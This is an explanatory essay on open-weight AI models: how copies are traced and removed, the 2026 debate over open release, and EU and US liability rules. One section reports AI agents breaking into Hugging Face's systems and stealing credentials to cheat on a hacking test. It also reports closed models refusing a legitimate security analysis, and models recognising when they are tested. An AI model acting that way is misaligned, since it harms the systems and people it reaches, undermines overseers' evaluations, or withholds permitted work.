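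| Lineage test | One model descends from another | Whoever can provide the weights or answer queries | It can survive fine-tuning, but merging and disguise cause problems |
| Digital signature | A file is exactly what the developer published | The developer signs it and the user checks it | Any change breaks it |

A text watermark makes some word choices slightly more common. In a simple version, software uses a secret rule to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, and the model favours one half. Ordinary text would contain about 100 favoured tokens in every 200. If a passage has 130, someone who knows the rule can be fairly confident that it carries the watermark, because fewer than 1 in 50,000 ordinary passages would score that high by chance. If fine-tuning weakens the preference and the count falls to 108, the result is very weak evidence of a watermark, because about one in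 seven ordinary passages would score at least that high.

Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (deleting some of the weights) could each make current watermarks undetectable. People routinely make these changes to open-weight models without trying to hide anything.

Lineage tests look more promising, partly because they don't require the developer to plan ahead. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) compared the weights of 21 open-weight models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic et al., 2025) used only the models' answers, which would let a developer test a commercial service without seeing its weights. Across more than 600 models, this method found 80–90% of the derived models,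 and 90–95% of its matches were right.

Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, and their makers weren't trying to deceive the test. A larger share of matches would be wrong on a hub where few models descend from the one in question. Casper and colleagues add that current methods struggle with merged models and with distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another's answers. Comparing every pair of models on a hub of 2 million would take about 2 trillion comparisons. A hub could instead compare each upload with a few hundred popular originals, which would be enough for many licence and safety questions.

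A developer can sign a model file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models. A user who checked the signature would have noticed that the Qwen model with the hidden backdoor wasn't Alibaba's original. But a missing signature doesn't stop anybody from running a model, and someone who wants a model without refusals has no reason to check.

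Even a perfect tracing method identifies a model, not its user. If a bank finds a watermark in a scam email, it may learn which developer trained the model. The developer has no account to look up, so it can't tell the bank who sent the email.

### What model hubs can remove

Hubs such as Hugging Face can still control access to the copies they store. They can delete a model, close the account that posted it, or require people to request access through a form. On a demonstration page for Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, people have to log in and apply, and somebody reviews each request by hand. This restores part of the check that a developer makes when it opens an account for someone, but only until an approved person passes the files on.

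Civitai, a website where people share image models, is a good test of what removing models achieves. Many of the models there were small add-on files that taught an image model to reproduce one person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models, many of them on Civitai, that could produce fake images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women.

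Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues cite that report as evidence that hubs struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

The ban may still have had some effect. The re-uploaded models number about a seventh of Hawkins and colleagues' total, so many others may have become harder to find. The two counts used different methods, though, and nobody knows how many copies people had already saved or posted elsewhere. Replacements were also easy to make, since 20 pictures of a person and 15 minutes on a good home computer could be enough.

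Hugging Face's own removals have had similar limits. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for racism, but copies remained available on the Internet Archive. Users can also restore a model after its developer removes it. In August 2024 the company Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, though not as a sanction for misuse, and other users quickly put up a replacement on Hugging Face.

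A hub can automatically block exact copies by comparing file fingerprints, but changing a single weight produces a new fingerprint. Suppose ten altered copies of a banned model are online and moderators have a 70% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, they will remove seven copies on average, but there is about a 3% chance that they will remove all ten. Somebody who knows where to look will probably still find one. Casual users may give up, particularly if the remaining copies have meaningless names and don't appear in searches.

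So hubs are most useful when they act before many people have made copies. Lineage tests could help by matching altered copies to the banned original. A hub could also require uploaders to name the original model, although someone trying to avoid a ban would have little reason to answer truthfully.

### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Many people use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them. That company has much the same controls as the developer of a closed model, so it can do most of the monitoring that the open-weight developer can't, though only for its own customers. A host that advertises privacy and few refusals may not want to monitor them.

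Hosts matter most for large models. Cornelißen reports that even the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, so the model mainly suits hosting companies and firms with their own clusters of AI chips. Under Z.AI's licence, a company that rents out the model and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.AI before using it commercially. This rule could give Z.AI some influence over the largest cloud platforms. Smaller hosts don't need a review, though they are probably less able to monitor their customers. Image models are much smaller, so their users can often run them without a host.

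Model hosts depend on other firms. OctoML supplied Civitai with computing power for generating images. It ended the relationship in December 2023, after 404 Media reported that people were using the site to create sexual images that could depict children. Civitai kept operating without OctoML.

App stores can remove products built on open-weight models. Apple took down several apps in April 2024 after 404 Media showed that their makers advertised them for creating nude images of people without consent. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of similar apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies removed some of them. In both cases, the stores had accepted the apps and acted after outsiders reported them. Removing an app also doesn't stop websites from offering the same service or people from running the model themselves.

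Payment firms have strong influence over businesses that need card payments. Civitai cited pressure from payment companies as one reason for its ban on models of real people. It lost its card processor the same month anyway, because the processor didn't want to support a site with explicit AI-made images. So payment firms can change a company's rules faster than most developers could by suing. But they may also cut off lawful adult material, and they have no influence over someone who uses a free model at home.

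All these companies can act without knowing everything a user does. An app store can judge an app by its advertising, and a payment firm can judge the business it pays. They are therefore better at stopping commercial services than individuals, and they can't easily tell which developer's model a service uses.

### Guessing at private use from public evidence

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signs of what people do with private copies. A developer could study abuse of comparable models that companies run as a service, and assume that people try similar things with downloaded models. It could also test modified versions that people post publicly. Developers, hubs and hosts could warn one another when they find a new kind of misuse.

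Suppose a company that runs a closed model finds that criminals are using it to imitate the voices of bank staff in a new kind of phone scam. The developer of a comparable open-weight model can't check whether its own users are doing this or punish them, but it can test whether its model could be used this way. It can then warn banks, which can look for the scam whichever model the criminals use.

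Indirect evidence is much worse for estimating amounts, because people who avoid hosted services are missing from the data no matter how much of it a developer collects.

Checking publicly posted models leaves a similar gap. A developer can find and test a version that somebody has advertised as "uncensored", but a group that fine-tunes a model for its own attacks has no reason to publish it. Tse and colleagues accept that these techniques "do not close the visibility gap".

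### Copies that nobody can recall

Filtering can still prevent some harmful answers from a private copy, and lineage tests can sometimes link a public copy to its original. Developers cannot yet take back a copy or see what its owner does with it.

A developer could encrypt the weights so that chips decrypt them only with a key the developer controls. It could then stop a faulty model from being used by withholding the key. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated such methods on a model near the current frontier. If they did work, users would again depend on the developer's permission, which many of them choose open-weight models partly to avoid. And if one user extracted the decrypted weights and published them, the developer could not recall those copies either.

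## Is the loss of developer control a reason against open release?

The loss of developer control is a reason against open release, but its strength depends on the model. Losing the power to monitor and withdraw a model matters little if people can already download an equally capable one, and much more if the model can do something dangerous that no other open model can.

The dispute became prominent in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict them. Anthropic didn't sign, and Dario Amodei replied three days later.

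### The case for caution

Amodei wrote in his post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. He thinks that danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are published, since a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army.

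Developer control matters more for Amodei's second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk here because their developers give up that control. But he argues that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models wouldn't help, because an attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests would have to apply in China too.

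The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, similarly describes the risk from publishing highly capable hacking models as "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Because an open developer can't correct its mistakes after release, it has to leave a margin of safety beforehand. Tse and colleagues suggest setting the margin by considering where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do once modified, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws might therefore be safe enough for a monitored API but too dangerous to publish. If hospitals and power companies fixed flaws faster, the same model might become safe enough to publish.

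Tse and colleagues let developers judge how to weigh these four factors, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model. They also cite a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A developer could then measure the danger wrongly and leave too small a margin.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit if its open competitors had to pass difficult tests. Amodei denies that this is his aim. AISI doesn't sell models, so it doesn't have this commercial interest.

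### The case for openness

CBS News reported that more than 70 companies had signed the July letter, and by 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270 companies and organisations. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that open models let organisations choose a cheaper model for simple tasks, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also think closed models can be dangerous, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and because a few large providers become single points of failure.

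*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of some of these benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. Researchers simulating how people behave online may need a model to write toxic posts, which most closed models would suppress. Scientists who need to repeat an old experiment can't do so after a closed developer retires the model they used.

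The benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights alone don't reveal the training data, which researchers need to answer some questions about bias. They also doubt that open models will do much to reduce the power of the few companies that make AI chips.

Many of the signatories have a commercial interest too. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face and Ollama help distribute them. Another signatory, Venice, sells access to models that rarely refuse requests. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they keep their most capable models closed.

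Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes its claim that openness makes it easier to develop safeguards. Outside researchers do need weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's own, and the methods they invent may also protect closed models. But someone with a copy of an open model can remove a safeguard no matter how many people helped design it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

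The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published earlier that month, provides an example. It describes how AI agents used a malicious dataset to get into the company's systems, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI, whose agents they were, later explained that they had been looking for information to help them cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

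Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems.

This is good evidence that a defender may need a model that no outside company can block. The attack also came from closed models that their own developer was running, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent it. In a reply to Amodei, the programmer who blogs as antirez argues that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks, and that the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading AI company. The Hugging Face attack supports his view of where accidents may start, but it is weak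 evidence about how often outsiders would misuse an open model.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The developer of a closed model could approve security teams in advance, so that its filters wouldn't block them during an emergency. That would have solved the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.

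The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face would probably also have hindered an attacker who submitted the same commands, while GLM-5.2 could have helped either one.

### What does publishing the weights add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should compare the risk of an open model with the risk that closed models and existing tools already pose. They call the added risk "marginal risk". An open model that explains a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia already provides the same information.

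Their method has six steps:

1. Identify who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could improve the defences.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The six studies might still have been right about the dangers, but they hadn't shown that open models increased them.

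They then applied the method themselves to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because people without technical skills could use models fine-tuned to depict a particular person, like the ones that Civitai later banned.

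A simple calculation shows what the marginal risk depends on. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a new model if they could download it. If the developer offers it only through a monitored service, its controls stop a share *s* of them. Of the people it stops, a share *r* find another model that works just as well. Publishing the weights then lets this many more people succeed:

1,000 × s × (1 − r)

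Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and the developer's controls would stop 40% of them. If 90% of those stopped could find a substitute, publishing the weights adds 40 successful offenders. If only 20% could find one, it adds 320. If the controls would stop only 10% of the original group, and 20% of those stopped could find a substitute, it adds 80. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores both the benefits to defenders and the size of the harm. One additional biological attack could matter more than hundreds of additional scams.

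In this calculation, the risk of releasing one more open model is also separate from the risk of open models as a group. Open image models made it much easier to create fake sexual images, but people already have copies of these models, so another of the same quality would add little risk. A better video model could add more, and the Internet Watch Foundation saw offenders quickly adopt new video models in 2025.

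The finding about software flaws looks less secure at the end of 2026 and needs updating. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find flaws automatically. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this doesn't prove that the attackers used open weights.

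Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. Those dangers are one of the main reasons to want a margin of safety, so a low estimate of marginal risk doesn't remove the need for one.

### How soon would an equivalent model appear anyway?

If people can soon download an equally capable model from someone else, withholding this one only delays misuse. AISI estimated the delay for hacking by comparing open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

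The research organisation Epoch AI also tracks the gap in both hacking and general ability. Its *Open-weight models* summarises the results since 2025.

| Source and date | What it measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
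| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |

These estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, but Epoch's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened again. Epoch's estimates for general ability barely changed.

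A single test can be misleading. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch's cyber index placed the same model six to seven months behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

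AISI warns that the gap could change, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a gap of six to seven months puts it at about the level of closed models from January or February, before those advances. Open models may match them after the same delay or take longer. AISI's results cover only hacking, so they can't show how soon an open model might provide dangerous help with biology.

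A gap of about six months can support either side. Supporters of openness can say that withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent will appear within months. AISI says the gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. But defenders can't use that time fully if the closed models refuse to help them, as happened to Hugging Face.

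The argument that someone else will publish an equivalent model is also partly circular. If five developers plan to release similar models in the same month, each can truthfully say its own release adds almost nothing, yet nobody could download such a model if all five waited. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. But a developer that looks only at its own release will underestimate that risk.

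Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model would address this problem if governments agreed to it. Without an agreement, a cautious developer mainly controls how soon it releases its own model. This timing matters most for the developer of the leading open model, because nobody can yet download a substitute.

Nobody knows how large the gap between open and closed models would be if the leading open developers stopped publishing. Amodei believes that Chinese developers keep it small partly by distilling American models. If he's right, closed developers could slow open models' progress by protecting their services better. The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much of that progress comes from distillation.

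### How much misuse does monitoring stop?

Closed developers report many bans, but not what share of violations they catch or what the banned users do next.

Tests suggest that hosted safeguards make some difference. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied when the request was repeated a few times. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing. Anthropic's closed models, by contrast, refused to help with a large part of Hugging Face's investigation. But Hugging Face was an honest user, and a determined attacker would probably spend longer trying to disguise the requests.

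People can also avoid a closed service's controls by switching to an open model, as some of the offenders on dark-web forums did. A capable open model can therefore weaken other companies' safeguards as well as its own developer's. If most people banned from a closed service found an equally good open model the same day, monitoring the closed service would prevent little of their misuse.

Tests with planted violations could show how many a developer catches, but they wouldn't show how many banned users switch to an open model.

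### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The answer probably depends on the type of misuse. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article thinks that's overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

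The makers of the Firefox browser publish some security fixes in its code before users receive the update, so an attacker who works quickly can still exploit flaws that defenders have already found and repaired. Epoch AI tested this situation and reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to create working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

This result shows that finding more flaws isn't enough to protect people. Mozilla could reduce the danger to Firefox users by sending them each fix sooner after publishing it, but people who install updates late, as many owners of Ollama servers do, would still be exposed.

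Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. DeepSeek's model was less capable in these simulations, but its low price would let either side make many more attempts.

Amodei expects attackers to have a larger advantage in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials. A defence could take years, even with a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. He is forecasting what future models could do, and he says testing should settle the question. But the signatories' example of defenders using comparable models comes from computer security, so it doesn't address his concern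 about biology.

A victim of fake sexual images gains almost nothing from having the same model as the person who made them. Platforms can use AI to detect such images without everyone having a tool for making them.

No study has measured how much attackers and defenders each gained from the same release. Researchers could start by measuring how quickly attackers exploit known flaws and how quickly organisations fix them, both before and after a capable open model is released. They would still find it hard to separate the model's effect from that of other changes over the same period.

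### Should developers have this much control over users?

Even if monitoring worked perfectly, some people would object to giving a private company so much power. Kapoor and colleagues argue that closed developers alone decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for technology that increasingly influences what people read and how they communicate. The developer of an open model can set the initial rules, but others can change them to suit a different country, profession or purpose.

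A closed developer can also read many of its users' requests and stop supplying a model they depend on. According to AISI, one benefit of open models is that nobody can change or retire them once people have copies. People who distrust the developer, or the government that regulates it, may value this even if the developer has never abused its power.

But people who want to harm others are also free to change the rules. A woman whose classmate makes fake sexual images of her has no say in how he modifies the model. A developer with the power to stop him may be better for her than a model that nobody controls.

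Data on how often developers block legitimate work and how quickly they correct mistakes would help inform this disagreement, but wouldn't settle it. The Hugging Face case shows that such errors can matter in an emergency, but not how common they are. Even people who agreed on the error rate could still disagree about whether the protection was worth the loss of privacy and freedom.

When a model's weights are public, people who can't run a large model themselves still depend on a hosting company's rules. If they dislike those rules, they can use the same model through another host.

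## Who should answer in law for uses the developer cannot see?

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model to give debt advice, and the chatbot tells thousands of people to stop paying their rent. The start-up can read the conversations, but it may not know why its fine-tuning produced that advice. Although the model's developer never saw the conversations, it might have been able to warn the start-up or train a more robust model. If a tenant loses their home, both companies may have contributed.

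*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that whoever is accountable for a risk needs to know about it and have control over it. In an AI supply chain, one company often has the knowledge and another has the control. The paper proposes that the organisation using the AI should remain primarily responsible, and that the others should be responsible according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems fair, but a regulator would need evidence from all of them to divide the responsibility, and each can see only part of the supply chain, up to its "accountability horizon".

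A law can place duties at several points in the chain, and each choice can go wrong in its own way.

| Who has the duty | What they can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test, change and document the model before release | It bans useful modifications, monitors customers more closely, or answers for changes it couldn't foresee |
| Company or person that modifies the model | Test the effect of the changes and add safeguards | Small firms give up or ignore the rule, and malicious modifiers stay anonymous |
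| Deployer | Check answers, monitor use and withdraw the product | It answers for faults it can't find, and the developer may do less about safety |
| Host | Suspend customers or remove copies | It removes lawful models to be safe, and users move elsewhere |

Hosts that run open-weight models for customers avoid much of the mismatch because they can keep logs and cut customers off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should recognise that firms providing access to models are often the best positioned to act. But a duty on these hosts would not cover someone who runs a model at home.

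Model hubs only store the files. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a service that ignores a valid report can lose its protection from liability. But a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests isn't necessarily illegal, so this law doesn't clearly require a hub to remove one.

### What the EU requires of developers

A foundation model is roughly what the EU's AI Act calls a "general-purpose AI model". The Act's "provider" is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Since August 2025, providers have had to prepare two sets of documents. One describes for regulators how the provider trained and tested the model. The other must help companies that want to build the model into their own products to understand what it can do and to meet their own legal duties. It covers the model's intended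 tasks, acceptable use policy, licence and training data, and the technical requirements for using it.

These documents pass information downstream, but the Act does less to send information back to the model's developer. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, companies that use such a system, for example to sort job applications, will have to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents, first to the system's provider. That provider may be an app maker that built on somebody else's model, and the Act doesn't explicitly require the app maker to tell the model's developer.

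Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documents. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and let people use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or sets extra conditions for companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence therefore probably doesn't qualify, because it requires the largest companies to ask for permission.

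The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

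EU law requires the most from open developers whose models are the most capable, but it doesn't give them a way to see private use. A developer can run all the required tests before release and still report no incidents because nobody told it about those that occurred.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The modifier then has to document its own changes and any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for such models. When the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of a fixed figure instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

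A third of the original training compute is a very large amount for a modification. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and somebody fine-tunes all its weights on another 300 million, the amount of text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The compute for a given model grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning takes about 0.002% of the compute used in the original training. The modifier could use more than 16,000 times as much before reaching the threshold. Removing only the model's refusals takes even less.

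Improving an existing model can also be cheap. In earlier research discussed in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), most methods for improving a model after training raised test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The threshold therefore covers companies that train a largely new model but misses nearly everyone who makes an existing one more dangerous. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach it. The advantage is that a clinic fine-tuning a model on its letters doesn't have to follow the AI Act's rules for model providers.

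Under the guidelines, a company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. This happens when the developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and the company builds the model into a product for the EU market. The company may then have to document training it knows very little about.

### What the Code of Practice asks after release

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused.

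For models with systemic risk, the Code asks signatories to keep monitoring after release. A developer that runs its model in its own products has to monitor it there. The Code also suggests collecting user feedback, offering channels for reports, paying people who find faults, and watching software repositories, forums and social media for patterns of use. A developer that releases open weights can do all of that. It could have found the GitHub projects that 10a Labs counted, but not a fraudster who keeps their use of the model secret.

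The Code also asks signatories to look for serious incidents in police reports, news coverage and research, and to tell downstream companies and users how to report them. Once a developer knows its model was involved, it has two days to file a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

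Under the Code, developers should have safeguards in place before release that can withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. Developers may take their method of distribution into account. This should lead to stricter testing of open models. But Casper and colleagues found that no available safeguard reliably withstands removal by a determined person who has the weights. A developer that followed the requirement literally might have to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model or keep the weights private.

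### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not seem to have publicly fined any model developer in the first months. That is weak evidence of inactivity, since the Commission can question a developer without announcing it, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. But without a public fine, nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will interpret the duty to monitor an open model.

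The power to recall a model would achieve much less if its weights were public, because the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Victims may instead seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so victims can claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can be liable as if they had made it. The directive doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts a modified model would probably be exempt. If a company sold a product built on that model, the victim could sue the company, which would struggle to recover the cost from the volunteer.

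### California and New York

American state laws require less of developers after release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. When developers release such a model, they must publish a report that includes any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

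The two laws differ little on what a developer must do once other people deploy or modify its model.

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer monitor other companies' use? | No general duty | No general duty |
| When must it report a critical safety incident? | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
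| Does publishing the weights exempt it? | No | No |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under both laws, a developer that looks hard for incidents has more to report than one that doesn't. This discourages developers from looking, although those that want to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity still have reason to. California partly offsets this by letting members of the public report incidents to the state. A hospital that suffered an attack could report it even if the model's developer never found out, as long as somebody recognised the model.

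California's definition adds the computing power used in later modifications to that of the original training. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's largest model could therefore arguably count as the developer of a new one, even if its fine-tuning used far less computing power than the EU's one-third threshold. But the heaviest duties depend on revenue, so they wouldn't apply to the volunteers who make most uncensored models.

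### Should the law regulate people who modify models?

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI looked for a way to cover risky modifications without regulating everyone who fine-tunes a model. They considered regulating the people who modify models, regulating the original developers, and relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Rules for modifiers would let a regulator act directly against the person who removed a safeguard. But there are many thousands of modifiers, many of them individuals or small firms that may not be able to test a model or know how its developer trained it. Some would stop modifying models, and others would break the rules and hope that nobody enforced them.

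Rules for developers cover far fewer companies and build on checks that many of them already make. But Williams and colleagues warn that developers might ban modifications altogether or keep chat logs longer to prove they comply. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it wasn't allowed to do itself. Most important for open weights, many of the possible duties, such as monitoring customers or limiting what they can change, are impractical once people have downloaded the model.

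With liability law, lawmakers do not need to write detailed rules in advance. But a victim would have to prove that somebody's carelessness caused the harm, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance and a requirement that original developers consider how people might modify their models. Governments would then watch for harm and regulate modifiers only if the other measures proved insufficient. The researchers found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification had caused harm, perhaps because news reports rarely establish which model somebody used or whether anyone had modified it.

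If governments do regulate modifiers, the researchers suggest first asking whether the original model is regulated. If it is, modifiers would have duties when they knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risks. Those reasons could include a warning from the developer, a large gain in dangerous abilities or heavy use of computing power. These modifiers would have to register and then show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it.

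This test is better than a compute threshold at catching people who remove refusals, because it is based directly on the safeguards. It would still leave out many models that people use for fraud or sexual images, since these are often too small for rules aimed at the most capable models. It also depends on people coming forward. A regulator could find a company such as Venice, which commissioned a version of a Mistral model that rarely refuses, because it has a name and customers. But an anonymous volunteer who posts a similar model has little reason to register, and the regulator may not know which country they live in.

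### Could rules for deployers make AI less safe?

Regulating only deployers, and not the developer, could reduce safety, even though deployers know the most about how people use their products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen using game theory, which studies how people or companies choose when the result depends on what others do.

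The paper models a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's AI for a particular market. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety. The specialist then adds to that investment, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both, and neither can evade the rule.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers will pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

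developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's contribution)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²

Without any rules, each company contributes 0.25, because contributing more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5. Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can then contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply the full 0.49 and can still earn a tiny profit.

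| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

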